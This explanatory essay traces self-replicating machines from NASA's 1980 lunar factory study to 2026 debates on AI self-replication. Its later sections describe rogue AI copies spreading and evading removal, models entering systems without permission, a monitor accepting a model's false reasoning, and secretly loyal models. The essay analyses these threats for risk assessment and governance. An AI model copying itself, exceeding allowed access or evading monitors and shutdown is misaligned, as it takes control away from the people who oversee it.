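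The exploration team wanted to avoid sending one mission after another to the same place. NASA launched Mariner 4 to Mars in 1964 but didn't launch its first Mars lander, Viking 1, until 1975. Viking also needed several hundred people on Earth, who had to specify major navigational changes 16 days ahead. In NASA's *Space Exploration*, the team proposed a single mission that would survey Titan, Saturn's largest moon, choose its own landing sites and study whatever it found. It would leave in 2000 or 2005, travel for five years and work for another five. The orbiter would carry two landers with rovers, about six atmospheric probes and an aircraft. Together the spacecraft would weigh 13 to 17 tonnes, with a 400-kilowatt nuclear power supply for the engines.

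The team thought the science would be harder to automate than the flying. On an unknown world, the machine would have to notice anything unusual, form a hypothesis, test it and replace the hypothesis if it failed. The expert systems of 1980, which applied rules written by specialists, could only sort data into categories people had already thought of.

The European probe Huygens landed on Titan in January 2005, but it followed a fixed programme and its batteries lasted only a few hours. NASA plans a 2028 launch for Dragonfly, a nuclear-powered drone that will fly from place to place on Titan. Language models can now suggest and revise hypotheses, the ability that the team found missing, but no planetary spacecraft yet runs its own research programme.

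The members of the study also guessed when materials from space would first help an interstellar mission. Their 14 answers ranged from 1995 to 2100. The median was 2028, which now looks much too early.

### The lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design of the factory. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs, and other robots would dig up soil and carry it to the factory. Chemical plants would separate the soil into useful materials, workshops would turn those into parts, and more robots would assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setup, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

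The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could land about that much. Its estimates of the parts' total mass ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes, and its estimates of power ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal figure of 1.7. That is about 150 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram the factory made, which is plausible for metal parts, since smelting aluminium on Earth takes about 14 kilowatt-hours a kilogram, but making chips takes far more. Another design in the same study might have needed gigawatts, so these numbers show only that the idea was not absurd. A full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, which would fit on a cheap memory stick today.

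The more chemical elements the factory used, the harder it would be to get all its materials from lunar soil. With 18 elements, it would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of machinery, or 4,500 tonnes to copy itself. With the 84 elements that American industry used, it would need almost 300,000 tonnes, because some are very rare on the Moon. In either case, the first 90% of the material would take no more than 1,400 tonnes of soil. The team therefore suggested that importing the last 5 to 10% from Earth might be cheaper, even though the need for imports would grow with every new copy.

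The growth schedule is slower than it first appears, because the team counted in working years and allowed two calendar years for each. Presumably they did so because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. The table gives the team's output figures for factories that each build their own copy and for factories that all work together on one copy at a time.

| Calendar years | Working years | Tonnes a year, building separately | Tonnes a year, building together |
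|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 36 | 18 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

The team compared the last figure to humanity's industrial output at the time. It is the least believable number in the table, because reaching it would require tens of millions of factories to work together on one construction job.

The same growth makes the project look implausibly profitable. Suppose investors want 10% a year and wait 20 years while the factory grows a thousandfold. They are then owed 6.7 times their original investment. If every 100 tonnes of factory makes goods worth that original investment each year, the factory can repay the whole debt in 6.7/1,000 of a year, or about two and a half days. The calculation assumes that buyers will want a thousand times as many goods at the same price, and Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that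 a flood of products would push prices down.

### What was missing, and what happened next

The study's own list of missing technologies, in NASA's *Technology Assessment of Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, is a useful test of progress. Much of it concerns workshop skills:

- casting metal, or pressing it from powder, without moulds made by hand
- getting rid of heat where there is no air
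- controlling cold welding, in which clean pieces of metal stick together in a vacuum
- cutting with lasers and electron beams
- giving robots better hands and eyes
- putting a factory manager's skills into a computer program

Elsewhere in the assessment, the team asked for machines that could learn, form hypotheses and understand ordinary language, though it did not expect people to direct robots in plain English soon. Forty-six years later, machines have made far more progress with language and hypotheses, and language models can explain cold welding very well. Progress with the workshop skills has been much slower, and nobody has run a foundry on the Moon.

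The team recommended starting with a laboratory demonstration, in which one robot would assemble a second from ready-made parts and the second would assemble a third. It estimated that this would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars. Under the plan, NASA would then have a factory on the Moon early in the 21st century, but it has not built one.

Later work on the idea stayed mostly on paper. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who championed space colonies, estimated that self-replicating industry in space would cost well under $10 billion, and in 1984 he said his institute would release plans within about four years. Freitas and Merkle cite a critic who says the plans never appeared. They also describe a 2002 lunar factory concept from Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University and a volunteer project that began updating the 1980 design in 2003. General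 Dynamics made preliminary designs and computer models of a self-replicating system for NASA, according to Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible*.

### Starting with 12 tonnes

The first machines on the Moon would not have to copy themselves. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan, first published in 2013, to land only 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years. People on Earth would control these modern machines remotely and use them to make cruder ones from poor local metal. Metzger and colleagues compare the cruder machines to those of the 1700s. The lunar workshops would then repeat the history of industry in a few decades, with Earth supplying knowledge and the parts the workshops could not yet make.

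Earth would at first send the Moon finished machines, later only boxes of electronics, and then only chips. Eventually the Moon would make its own chip-making equipment. Meanwhile, the machines' intelligence would rise from insect-like to lizard-like, mouse-like and monkey-like. AI has not developed in that order. Today's models can write software for a lunar factory, but robots still struggle with physical work that many animals would find easy.

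The 12 tonnes would grow into 156 tonnes of equipment, including 60 humanoid robots. In a faster version, 41 tonnes would grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 robots. Landing about three and a half times as much mass could therefore yield over 250 times as much equipment, so such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed speed of manufacturing.

Chips are the weakest part of the plan. One of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines weighs about 180 tonnes, more than the entire lunar industry in the smaller version of the plan. The lunar factories could make older kinds of chip with lighter equipment, but would probably have to import the best ones for much longer. Metzger and colleagues expected that after another couple of decades, robots would build chip-making machines as easily as people do. More than half that time has passed, and robots are still not close to doing this.

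The plan also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and operating it from Earth. Metzger's later paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), estimates that a crewed lunar outpost would take about 22% of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station. Developing the industry as well would bring the total to just under 30%. Governments could in principle afford this, but they would have to keep paying for decades before the industry could support itself.

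Work on lunar soil is at a much earlier stage. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, reported in 2023 that it had made solar cells from imitation lunar soil. In 2025 researchers at the University of Potsdam in Germany made solar cells on glass melted from a similar material. Both groups worked in laboratories on Earth. China plans to test making bricks from real soil on the Moon with its Chang'e-8 mission, near the end of the decade.

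The best demonstration on another world so far is MOXIE, which made oxygen from the thin Martian air aboard the Perseverance rover. It produced 122 grams in 16 runs between 2021 and 2023, enough for one astronaut to breathe for about three and a half hours. MOXIE worked well, but building a machine would be much harder than producing a gas.

### Probes that copy themselves between the stars

Robert Freitas, who co-edited the 1980 study, designed a self-copying starship the same year. He started from Daedalus, a British plan for a fusion-powered probe that would fly past a nearby star at 12% of the speed of light. Freitas's ship would have to stop at the star, so it would need far more fuel and weigh about 10 million tonnes at launch. It would carry a 433-tonne seed factory, which would land on a moon and spend about 500 years growing into an industry that could build more starships.

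NASA reports that Freitas envisaged self-copying probes searching a million stars within about 1,000 light-years in 10,000 years, with each generation taking about 1,000 years. Doubling every generation would produce only 1,024 probes in that time, so their number would have to roughly quadruple each generation to reach a million. At 12% of the speed of light, travelling 1,000 light-years takes about 8,300 years, which leaves little time for stops on the way to the farthest stars.

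Over longer periods, the delays hardly matter. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and more than ten billion years old, and probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in roughly a million years. In his 1980 paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*, the American physicist Frank Tipler argued that any civilisation advanced enough to send messages between stars would soon be able to build a self-copying probe, and would need to pay for only one. Even with slow rockets, its descendants would reach every star within 300 million years. Because we do not see such probes here, Tipler concluded that nobody has built them and that we are probably alone in the galaxy.

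Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They argued that Tipler had underestimated how fast the probes would multiply. Unchecked copies would eventually consume most of the matter in the galaxy, they said, so a sensible civilisation would never build them and would destroy any it found.

This argument has some merit. If a 433-tonne seed doubled every 1,000 years, it would in theory outweigh all the stars in the galaxy within about 120,000 years. Its copies couldn't grow that fast, because they would first have to travel to the material. A designer could also program each probe to stop after a few copies. The larger difficulty is that Sagan and Newman's argument requires every civilisation to be sensible, or the sensible ones to catch the rest, and a single exception in billions of years would be enough for Tipler's.

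But Tipler's observation is weaker than his logic, because nobody has searched the solar system well enough to rule out a small, silent machine on one of its millions of asteroids. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested looking for such machines, and thought that most of them might come from civilisations that had already died out.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, extended the problem to other galaxies in *Eternity in Six Hours*. In their scheme, self-copying machines take Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and faster ones could reach billions.

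A rough calculation supports the energy figure. The Sun emits about 8 × 10³⁰ joules in six hours, and accelerating a kilogram to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules. With perfect efficiency, that is enough to send about 5,000 tonnes to each of the 116 million galaxies, including the fuel for slowing down. The more doubtful assumptions are that machines can dismantle a planet and that a probe can still work after millions of years of collisions with dust. If both are right, Tipler's question becomes harder to answer, because the missing probes could have come from millions of galaxies instead of one.

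### What AI does in space in 2026

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made the first drives on another world that an AI had planned (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). Engineers gave Claude orbital images and elevation maps of the ground. Claude marked out a series of waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions, and wrote the commands in the language that human planners use.

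Before sending the plan to Mars, the engineers tested it on a simulated rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to R&D World. They had reason to be careful, because an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never got out. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the second drive, which covered 246 metres in two and a half hours.

Claude did this work on Earth, so it saved human planners some effort but didn't shorten the signal delay. Mars was then almost on the far side of the Sun, and each signal took about twenty minutes to arrive, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The rover's older software steered it around obstacles between waypoints. A machine explorer of the kind the 1980 team wanted would also have to decide where to go and why.

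Spacecraft have long made some of their own decisions. NASA's Remote Agent software ran the probe Deep Space 1 for parts of a few days in 1999. In 2025 a small satellite looked ahead along its path, detected clouds, and decided within 90 seconds where to point its camera. On the Moon, a 5-kilogram Chinese robot drove away from the Chang'e-6 lander in 2024, picked a viewpoint and photographed it. Firefly's Blue Ghost lander steered itself around hazards as it landed in March 2025. A few days later, Intuitive Machines' Athena tipped over on landing, so its drill and rovers did almost no work. NASA has also built three small rovers, called CADRE, to map a patch of the Moon as a team without step-by-step orders.

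Companies have much bigger plans for data centres in orbit, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight and there are no local residents to oppose construction. In May 2025 China launched 12 linked computing satellites. That November Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, and later ran and trained small language models on it. Google has announced two test satellites for early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

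Colossus 2 has a capacity of 946 megawatts, more than a million times the roughly 700 watts that one H100 uses. Supplying that much power in orbit would take about 3 square kilometres of solar panels. The station would also need more than a square kilometre of radiators, if they ran at room temperature, because there is no air to carry heat away. Google estimates that computing in orbit could compete with data centres on the ground if launch prices fall to around $200 a kilogram, perhaps in the mid-2030s. Falcon Heavy, one of the cheapest large rockets in regular use, costs several times that.

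This may be the best early market for a lunar factory. The factory could make the panels and radiators, which are heavy but fairly simple, and Earth could supply the chips, which are light and extremely hard to make. The factory would then be useful long before it could copy itself completely.

### Who would own the copies?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, including by using or occupying it. It also lets owners keep the objects they land or build there. A company that put one factory on the Moon would therefore probably own every copy the factory built, but not the ground underneath.

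The distinction between claiming land and using it matters little for one factory. But about 3 billion of the 1980 seeds would cover the whole Moon, and at one doubling every two calendar years they would reach that number in about 65 years. Their owner would then be using the whole Moon without having claimed any of it. Freitas and Gilbreath expected other countries to see an American factory as an attempt to seize the "common heritage of all mankind". They also warned that gas leaking from millions of factories could give the Moon enough of an atmosphere to spoil manufacturing that depends on a vacuum.

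Countries disagree about what miners may keep. A US law of 2015 gives American citizens ownership of the materials they extract in space, and Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 treats lunar resources as a common heritage, but fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, China and Russia do not. Over 50 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, under which mining is not in itself a claim to territory and "safety zones" are allowed around equipment. If each new copy of a machine had its own safety zone, the area covered by these zones would grow as fast as the machines spread.

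If one country leases a self-copying factory to another, and the factory builds copies from the second country's materials, either country could claim the copies. Freitas and Gilbreath suggested that the owner might collect royalties on each generation, or sell only "mule" factories, which can make goods but can't copy themselves. They expected a black market in kits that restore the mules' ability to copy themselves.

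The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so a licence could limit the number of copies. The existing rules for satellites would be a poor model. An operator that reserves radio frequencies for a large network has to launch its satellites on schedule or lose part of the reservation, which discourages companies from hoarding frequencies. Applied to self-copying factories, the same rule would reward the company whose factories multiplied fastest. A lunar licence would instead need to limit the number of copies or the area they cover, and no treaty sets such a limit.

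## Could people still direct and stop them?

People can switch off an AI system if they know where it is running and control the computers. They could lose that ability if copies spread to computers whose owners don't know about them, faster than anyone removes them. Even if every copy stays obedient, whoever commands them could gain more power than anyone else can check. A precaution against one of these dangers can make the other worse, because a machine that always obeys won't escape from its owner but will also carry out a dictator's orders.

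### Copies outside anyone's control

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes describe how a population of AI agents might establish itself without human control. In their scenario, somebody steals, leaks or publishes a capable model's weights, or the model escapes. The agents make money, for example through online fraud, and spend it on chips to run more copies. They spread the chips across many hidden sites so that the authorities can't shut down every site at once. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to such a population growing until it could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

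Fraud could pay for a lot of copies. In 2023 the FBI recorded about $2.9 billion in losses to email scams that trick businesses into paying criminals. If rogue agents took 5% of that, they would have $145 million a year, enough to rent about 8,300 data-centre chips nonstop at $2 an hour each.

In 2024 all this was a forecast about future models. Since then, agents have broken into poorly protected test computers and set up working copies there, so a rogue population might steal computing power instead of paying for it. Some of those agents ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download without stealing them. Zhou and Freeman's experiments also suggest that small models may soon be able to spread across household devices. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to break into but also to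 "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

Anthropic's incidents were quite different from METR's scenario. In an assessment of four cases, Anthropic reports that Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In each case, a single copy was working on the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated, pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight.

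The cases are still worrying, because people were slow to notice them. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. To look for others, the company searched about 481 million records of its models' work. In the worst case, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic later tested one of its newer monitoring programs on that record, the monitor accepted the model's reasoning. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

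### When does a population of copies grow?

Escaped copies spread if each one leaves more than one successor on average before somebody removes it, and die out if each leaves fewer. Suppose each copy makes a new one every 5 days on average. If copies last 4 days, each leaves 0.8 successors, so 1,000 copies shrink to about 107 after ten generations. If they last 10 days, each leaves 2 successors, and the same 1,000 copies grow to about a million after ten generations.

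In this example, the number of copies shrinks if the average copy lasts less than 5 days. Defenders can therefore either remove copies fast enough to keep the average below 5 days or stop enough new copies from starting, and they don't have to remove every copy at once. They have to block more than half of new copies if each copy would otherwise leave 2 successors, and more than 90% if each would leave 10.

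Luck matters a great deal at the beginning. If copies last 10 days on average and are equally likely to disappear at any moment, a population that starts with one copy still dies out half the time. With ten independent copies at the start, the chance of dying out is about one in a thousand. So responding quickly to the first few copies is far more effective than making the same effort a month later.

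### Which copies would be left?

An average can hide differences between copies. Suppose that out of 10,000 copies, 9,900 last 4 days and 100 last 10 days because they are better at avoiding notice. Each day, every 100 short-lived copies make 20 new ones and 25 are lost, so their number shrinks by 5%. Every 100 long-lived copies also make 20, but only 10 are lost, so their number grows by 10%.

| Day | Short-lived copies | Long-lived copies | Total |
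|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 15 | 4,587 | 418 | 5,005 |
| 30 | 2,125 | 1,745 | 3,870 |
| 45 | 984 | 7,289 | 8,273 |
| 60 | 456 | 30,448 | 30,904 |

In the first month, the total number of copies would fall by more than 60%, but almost half of the remaining copies would be the kind that is hard to remove. This shift is natural selection, which doesn't require any copy to want to survive. A defender who counted only the total might conclude that the problem was nearly over.

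Selection requires differences that copies pass on. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so the weights would rarely change by accident the way genes do. But an agent can rewrite its instructions and notes and hand them to its successors. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, such notes helped later copies. An agent could also try out changes deliberately, which would be much faster than waiting for useful ones to arise by chance.

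A copy that sends little traffic and uses little of its host's computing power will attract less attention, but it will also get less done and probably reproduce more slowly. If every copy runs the same model, a single weakness in that model may let defenders catch them all.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that escaped copies could get enough hardware to be dangerous. Zhou and Freeman themselves estimate that two million hijacked household devices would produce about as much text as 40 high-end data-centre chips. Companies and governments could use thousands of times more computing power to look for the copies, and would have better models. Owners of large chip clusters also tend to notice when someone else is using them.

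The copying itself may be visible too. Gadget Review's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate* points out that a company's security staff would probably notice a 100-gigabyte model crossing their network, and that ordinary malware spreads more efficiently. At 100 megabits a second, that transfer takes more than two hours. Slammer, a 376-byte worm from 2003, infected most of the roughly 75,000 computers it could reach within ten minutes. When the article came out, experts knew of no self-copying AI model spreading outside the laboratory.

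Agents that copy only their instructions and notes avoid the large transfer of the model itself, but the company that runs the model can refuse their requests, the company that rents out the server can close the account, and payment firms can block payments.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair vulnerable computers before a worm reaches them. Clark suggests that people may need to release agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. This would work best on computers that get regular updates. Many cheap household devices never get updates, and their owners may not know that the devices contain a computer.

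A worm can also attack the same machine repeatedly. Clark reports that the worm from the University of Toronto and its partners succeeded in about 37% of full attempts to attack a machine and copy itself there. If five copies tried the same machine and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time. But copies of one model often fail in the same way, so the true figure would be lower.

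Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research warned that people may soon have no way to stop a rogue AI, according to Gadget Review. The evidence supports his warning more for small models than for powerful ones. A small model on neglected devices might persist for years, as some malware has. Police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, in January 2021, but the network was operating again before the end of the year. A model that needs a rack of expensive chips can run undetected in far fewer places.

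But the limits on hardware apply only to copies that have to steal it or buy it in secret. A company or government that already owns a large data centre can run millions of copies legally.

### Obedient copies and the people who command them

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Companies depend on their staff in the same way. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to their company's work on Maven, a Pentagon project, and Google let its contract lapse. The project went on without Google. Refusal doesn't always stop a plan, but it can delay it and make it public.

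The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to carry it out. If an order needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is only 0.6%. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead, they will probably all obey or all refuse. The decision then rests with whoever trained the model or wrote its instructions.

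Surveillance could change first, because it requires no robots. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch some 16 million people, besides its many informers. If a government today used a model to read 5,000 tokens of each person's messages every day, a population of that size would require 80 billion tokens a day. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $80,000 a day, or about $29 million a year. Using a model would also remove the human readers who might feel sorry for a neighbour or tell a journalist.

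Physical force will depend on people for longer, since capable robots are still few. But a government that no longer needed many soldiers, officials or taxpayers would have less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that could replace most of its staff would have fewer employees who might object or resign.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. One of their concerns is that a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person while it appeared to serve everybody. If an army or civil service then adopted the model, every copy would share that loyalty. Ordinary tests might miss the loyalty if the model rarely showed it.

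No such case is publicly known. Mass surveillance is already practical, but the kind of coup Davidson and his colleagues describe would need AI that could replace far more of the people who keep a state running. Rival companies and governments would also have their own AI, which would protect the public better if many organisations had access to strong models than if only one did.

Developers could train models to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers must. That restores some of the protection that human staff provide, but it also means building machines that sometimes disobey the people in charge of them. Other safeguards don't depend on the machine's judgement. For instance, a law could require several people to approve any very large use of copies and an outside body to keep the records.

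### Replication as a red line

Many researchers have proposed that AI systems should not be allowed to copy themselves freely. The Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of scientists and industry leaders endorsed from 2017 onwards, called for strict controls on systems designed to copy or improve themselves in a way that could grow rapidly. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists who had met in Beijing went further, saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Neither statement is binding. The Beijing limit also applies to what a system is able to do, even if it never does it, and recent tests suggest that some open-weight models have already passed that limit.

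The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sets a yellow line for early warning and a red line for risk it considers intolerable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses self-replication as one of seven risks. For self-replication, it places most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it, and none above the red line. The February 2026 edition still has a chapter on self-replication. Two lines are more useful than one because the first gives developers time to react, but the laboratory can't make other developers respect either line.

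American companies have moved in the other direction. Early versions of their safety frameworks called for stronger precautions if a model could replicate itself. According to commentary on the site Live in the Future, Anthropic has since removed this ability from its highest triggers for precautions, and OpenAI has made it a research topic. The site claims these rules loosened while success rates in Palisade's tests rose from 6% to 81%.

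The dates don't fit that claim very well. Anthropic replaced its replication threshold in October 2024, and OpenAI moved replication to its research categories in April 2025. Claude Opus 4, the model that scored 6%, came out in May 2025, after both changes. Anthropic's new threshold concerned the ability to automate AI research, which can be dangerous even if a model never leaves its owner's servers. That danger is a sensible reason to add a threshold but a weaker reason to drop the old one, especially now that models have become much better at replicating.

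These frameworks bind a company only until it rewrites them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revised policy commits it to being open about risks and matching its rivals' safety efforts, but constrains it much less than the old one did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while its competitors pressed ahead.

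### Companies that stop themselves

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised more isolated test environments and tighter control of its model weights after an earlier security incident.

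OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test whether the barriers hold. It also requires safety cases (evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

Under the new rules, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At 50 tokens a second, a copy could write about 1,750 more tokens in that time, enough for a short program. That is a good response time, but somebody first has to notice the problem, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. A halt order also can't stop a copy that is already running on somebody else's computer.

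### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They warned that automated AI research might move faster than people could understand or control, and asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. Clark reports that the signatories include chief scientists and the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

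The letter doesn't call for a slowdown yet, because its signatories think the world lacks the means to carry one out. Competitors would need a way to check that everyone else had slowed down too. The letter also doesn't commit its signatories to anything. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car. He takes pacing to mean not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

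Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a possible US law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

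According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic has voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to secure its weights and improve alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

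A six-week delay affects Anthropic's position in the race more than it slows the race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. During the delay, rivals keep training and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, Anthropic had said in June that a pause by one company would achieve little, and that a useful slowdown would need several leading companies, clear rules for starting and ending it, and oversight that everybody trusted.

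Critics object to the plan for opposite reasons. Responding to the September essay, Dave Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would get rules that suited them (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the plan doesn't go far enough. He argues that Anthropic's best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate" and that its effort to lead pushes others to race (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

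Sacks has a point about concentration of power, because rules that only a few rich companies could meet would leave the strongest models in fewer hands. Independent evaluators inside those companies would help with both dangers, since they might notice a model escaping or an executive misusing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't veto the reports of the six METR staff now working there, although it can require narrow redactions. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on both.

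OpenAI's leaders have proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but these are not yet in place. Companies would raise the limits only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

### What governments have agreed

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help if copies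 spread across borders.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

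Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), though he can't require them to do it.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The compact doesn't exist yet, and Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait until there are international principles.

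The rules that bind companies are regional. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These laws make it harder to hide a problem, but none limits the pace of AI research.

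The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Uuk and colleagues note that the code of practice, which explains how to comply, lists loss of control as one of four such risks. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. But withdrawing an open-weight model doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.
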